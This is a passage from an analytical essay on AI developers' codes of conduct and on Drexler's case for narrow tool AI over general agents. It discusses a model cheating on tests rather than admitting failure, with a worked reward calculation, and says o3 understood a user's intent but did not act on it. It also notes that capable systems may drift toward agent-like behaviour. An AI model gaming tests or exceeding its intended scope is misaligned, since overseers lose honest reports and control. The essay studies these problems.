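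The contrast is easy to exaggerate, though. OpenAI also sets firm boundaries and keeps a chain of command that determines whose instructions count. Before the October revision, OpenAI had explained that benefiting humanity was the company's goal and not one that models should pursue autonomously. This limits the goals of a system that has hardly any limit on subject matter, which meets part of Drexler's concern. Microsoft's models will still need judgement to recognise a workaround, because no list can settle in advance whether reading the backup counts as one.

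Training can also undermine a written principle. Suppose a model scores 1 for passing a test and 0 for admitting failure, and a reviewer catches a share d of cheats and scores each of them −p instead. Cheating then earns 1 − d(1 + p) on average. If the reviewer catches one cheat in five, the penalty p must exceed 4 points before admitting failure scores better. With a smaller penalty, training will push the model towards cheating regardless of its code of conduct. Developers can change this by catching more cheats or by rewarding a model that admits it is stuck.

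The o3 results weaken the case for judgement alone, since that model evidently understood the user's intention and did not act on it. Better understanding helps only if training also leads the model to act on it. Both OpenAI and Anthropic try to do this by teaching the reasons behind their principles. But according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec, and Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs might not always match the constitution. Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, says the code is meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond.

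Judgement is also hard to specify. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they teach a model little about difficult cases. This criticism is serious because the document relies on examples to convey judgement. An example like the backup copy would be more useful, because the user's wishes and the reason for the rule may conflict.

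### Whether general systems displace narrow ones

Companies may not want narrow systems, even if they are safer. But Drexler thought the incentives to build risky, self-changing agents were "remarkably small", because a good set of services could do anything such an agent could. He expected competition to push people into handing fast tactical decisions to machines, as the US Army did with the Patriot's automatic mode, but not strategic decisions, where speed matters less and people can weigh the machines' advice.

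Mateusz summarises others' objections to tool AI. Agents that act are more useful than programs that only advise, so their owners will be tempted to get around the rules. The definition of a tool is vague enough that a company could follow its wording while defeating its purpose. A sufficiently capable system might also find that acting more like an agent helps with its task. Combining separate services takes work, so someone who wants a trip booked will pay for an assistant that carries results between search, calendar and payment services.

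The products on sale in 2026 support both sides. OpenClaw attracts users because one program can do many kinds of work, and robotics seems to be moving the same way. But Waymo has built a large taxi service with cars that do one job in a few areas. The website that carries Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* advertises specialised models for transcription, voices, images and code alongside a general reasoning model, and promotes several of them on price or speed.

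Cost explains much of this pattern. Suppose a specialised model costs $100,000 to develop and then does a job for 0.1 cents, while a general model already on the market does it for 1 cent. The specialised model pays for itself after about 11 million uses. A firm that transcribes phone calls will reach that number, but an office that needs an unusual report once a month never will. Narrow systems can therefore still be used for common, repetitive work, while general ones will be used for the many odd jobs, where it is hardest to say in advance what the system should be allowed to do.

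A product's name doesn't reliably show how narrow it is. Microsoft describes its coding model as agentic, meaning that it carries out work and doesn't merely suggest text. Code can control almost anything connected to a computer, so a coding agent with wide permissions is narrow only in that it has one kind of output. Drexler would ask how long its task lasts and what resources it may use, which is a more useful test than its label.

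Commercial pressure is strong enough that a purely voluntary commitment to narrow AI is unlikely to hold, though it has not eliminated narrow products. Governments showed a similar reluctance to accept limits in Geneva when they dropped the restriction on target types. Aguirre takes this pressure more seriously than Drexler does, so he wants legal caps on computation, and lighter liability for limited systems to make them cheaper to offer. He also acknowledges that cures for some diseases will take longer to arrive without AGI, which Keep The Future Human calls "a real cost". The length of the delay depends on how much specialists can achieve with good tools, and AlphaFold is an encouraging example but only one.
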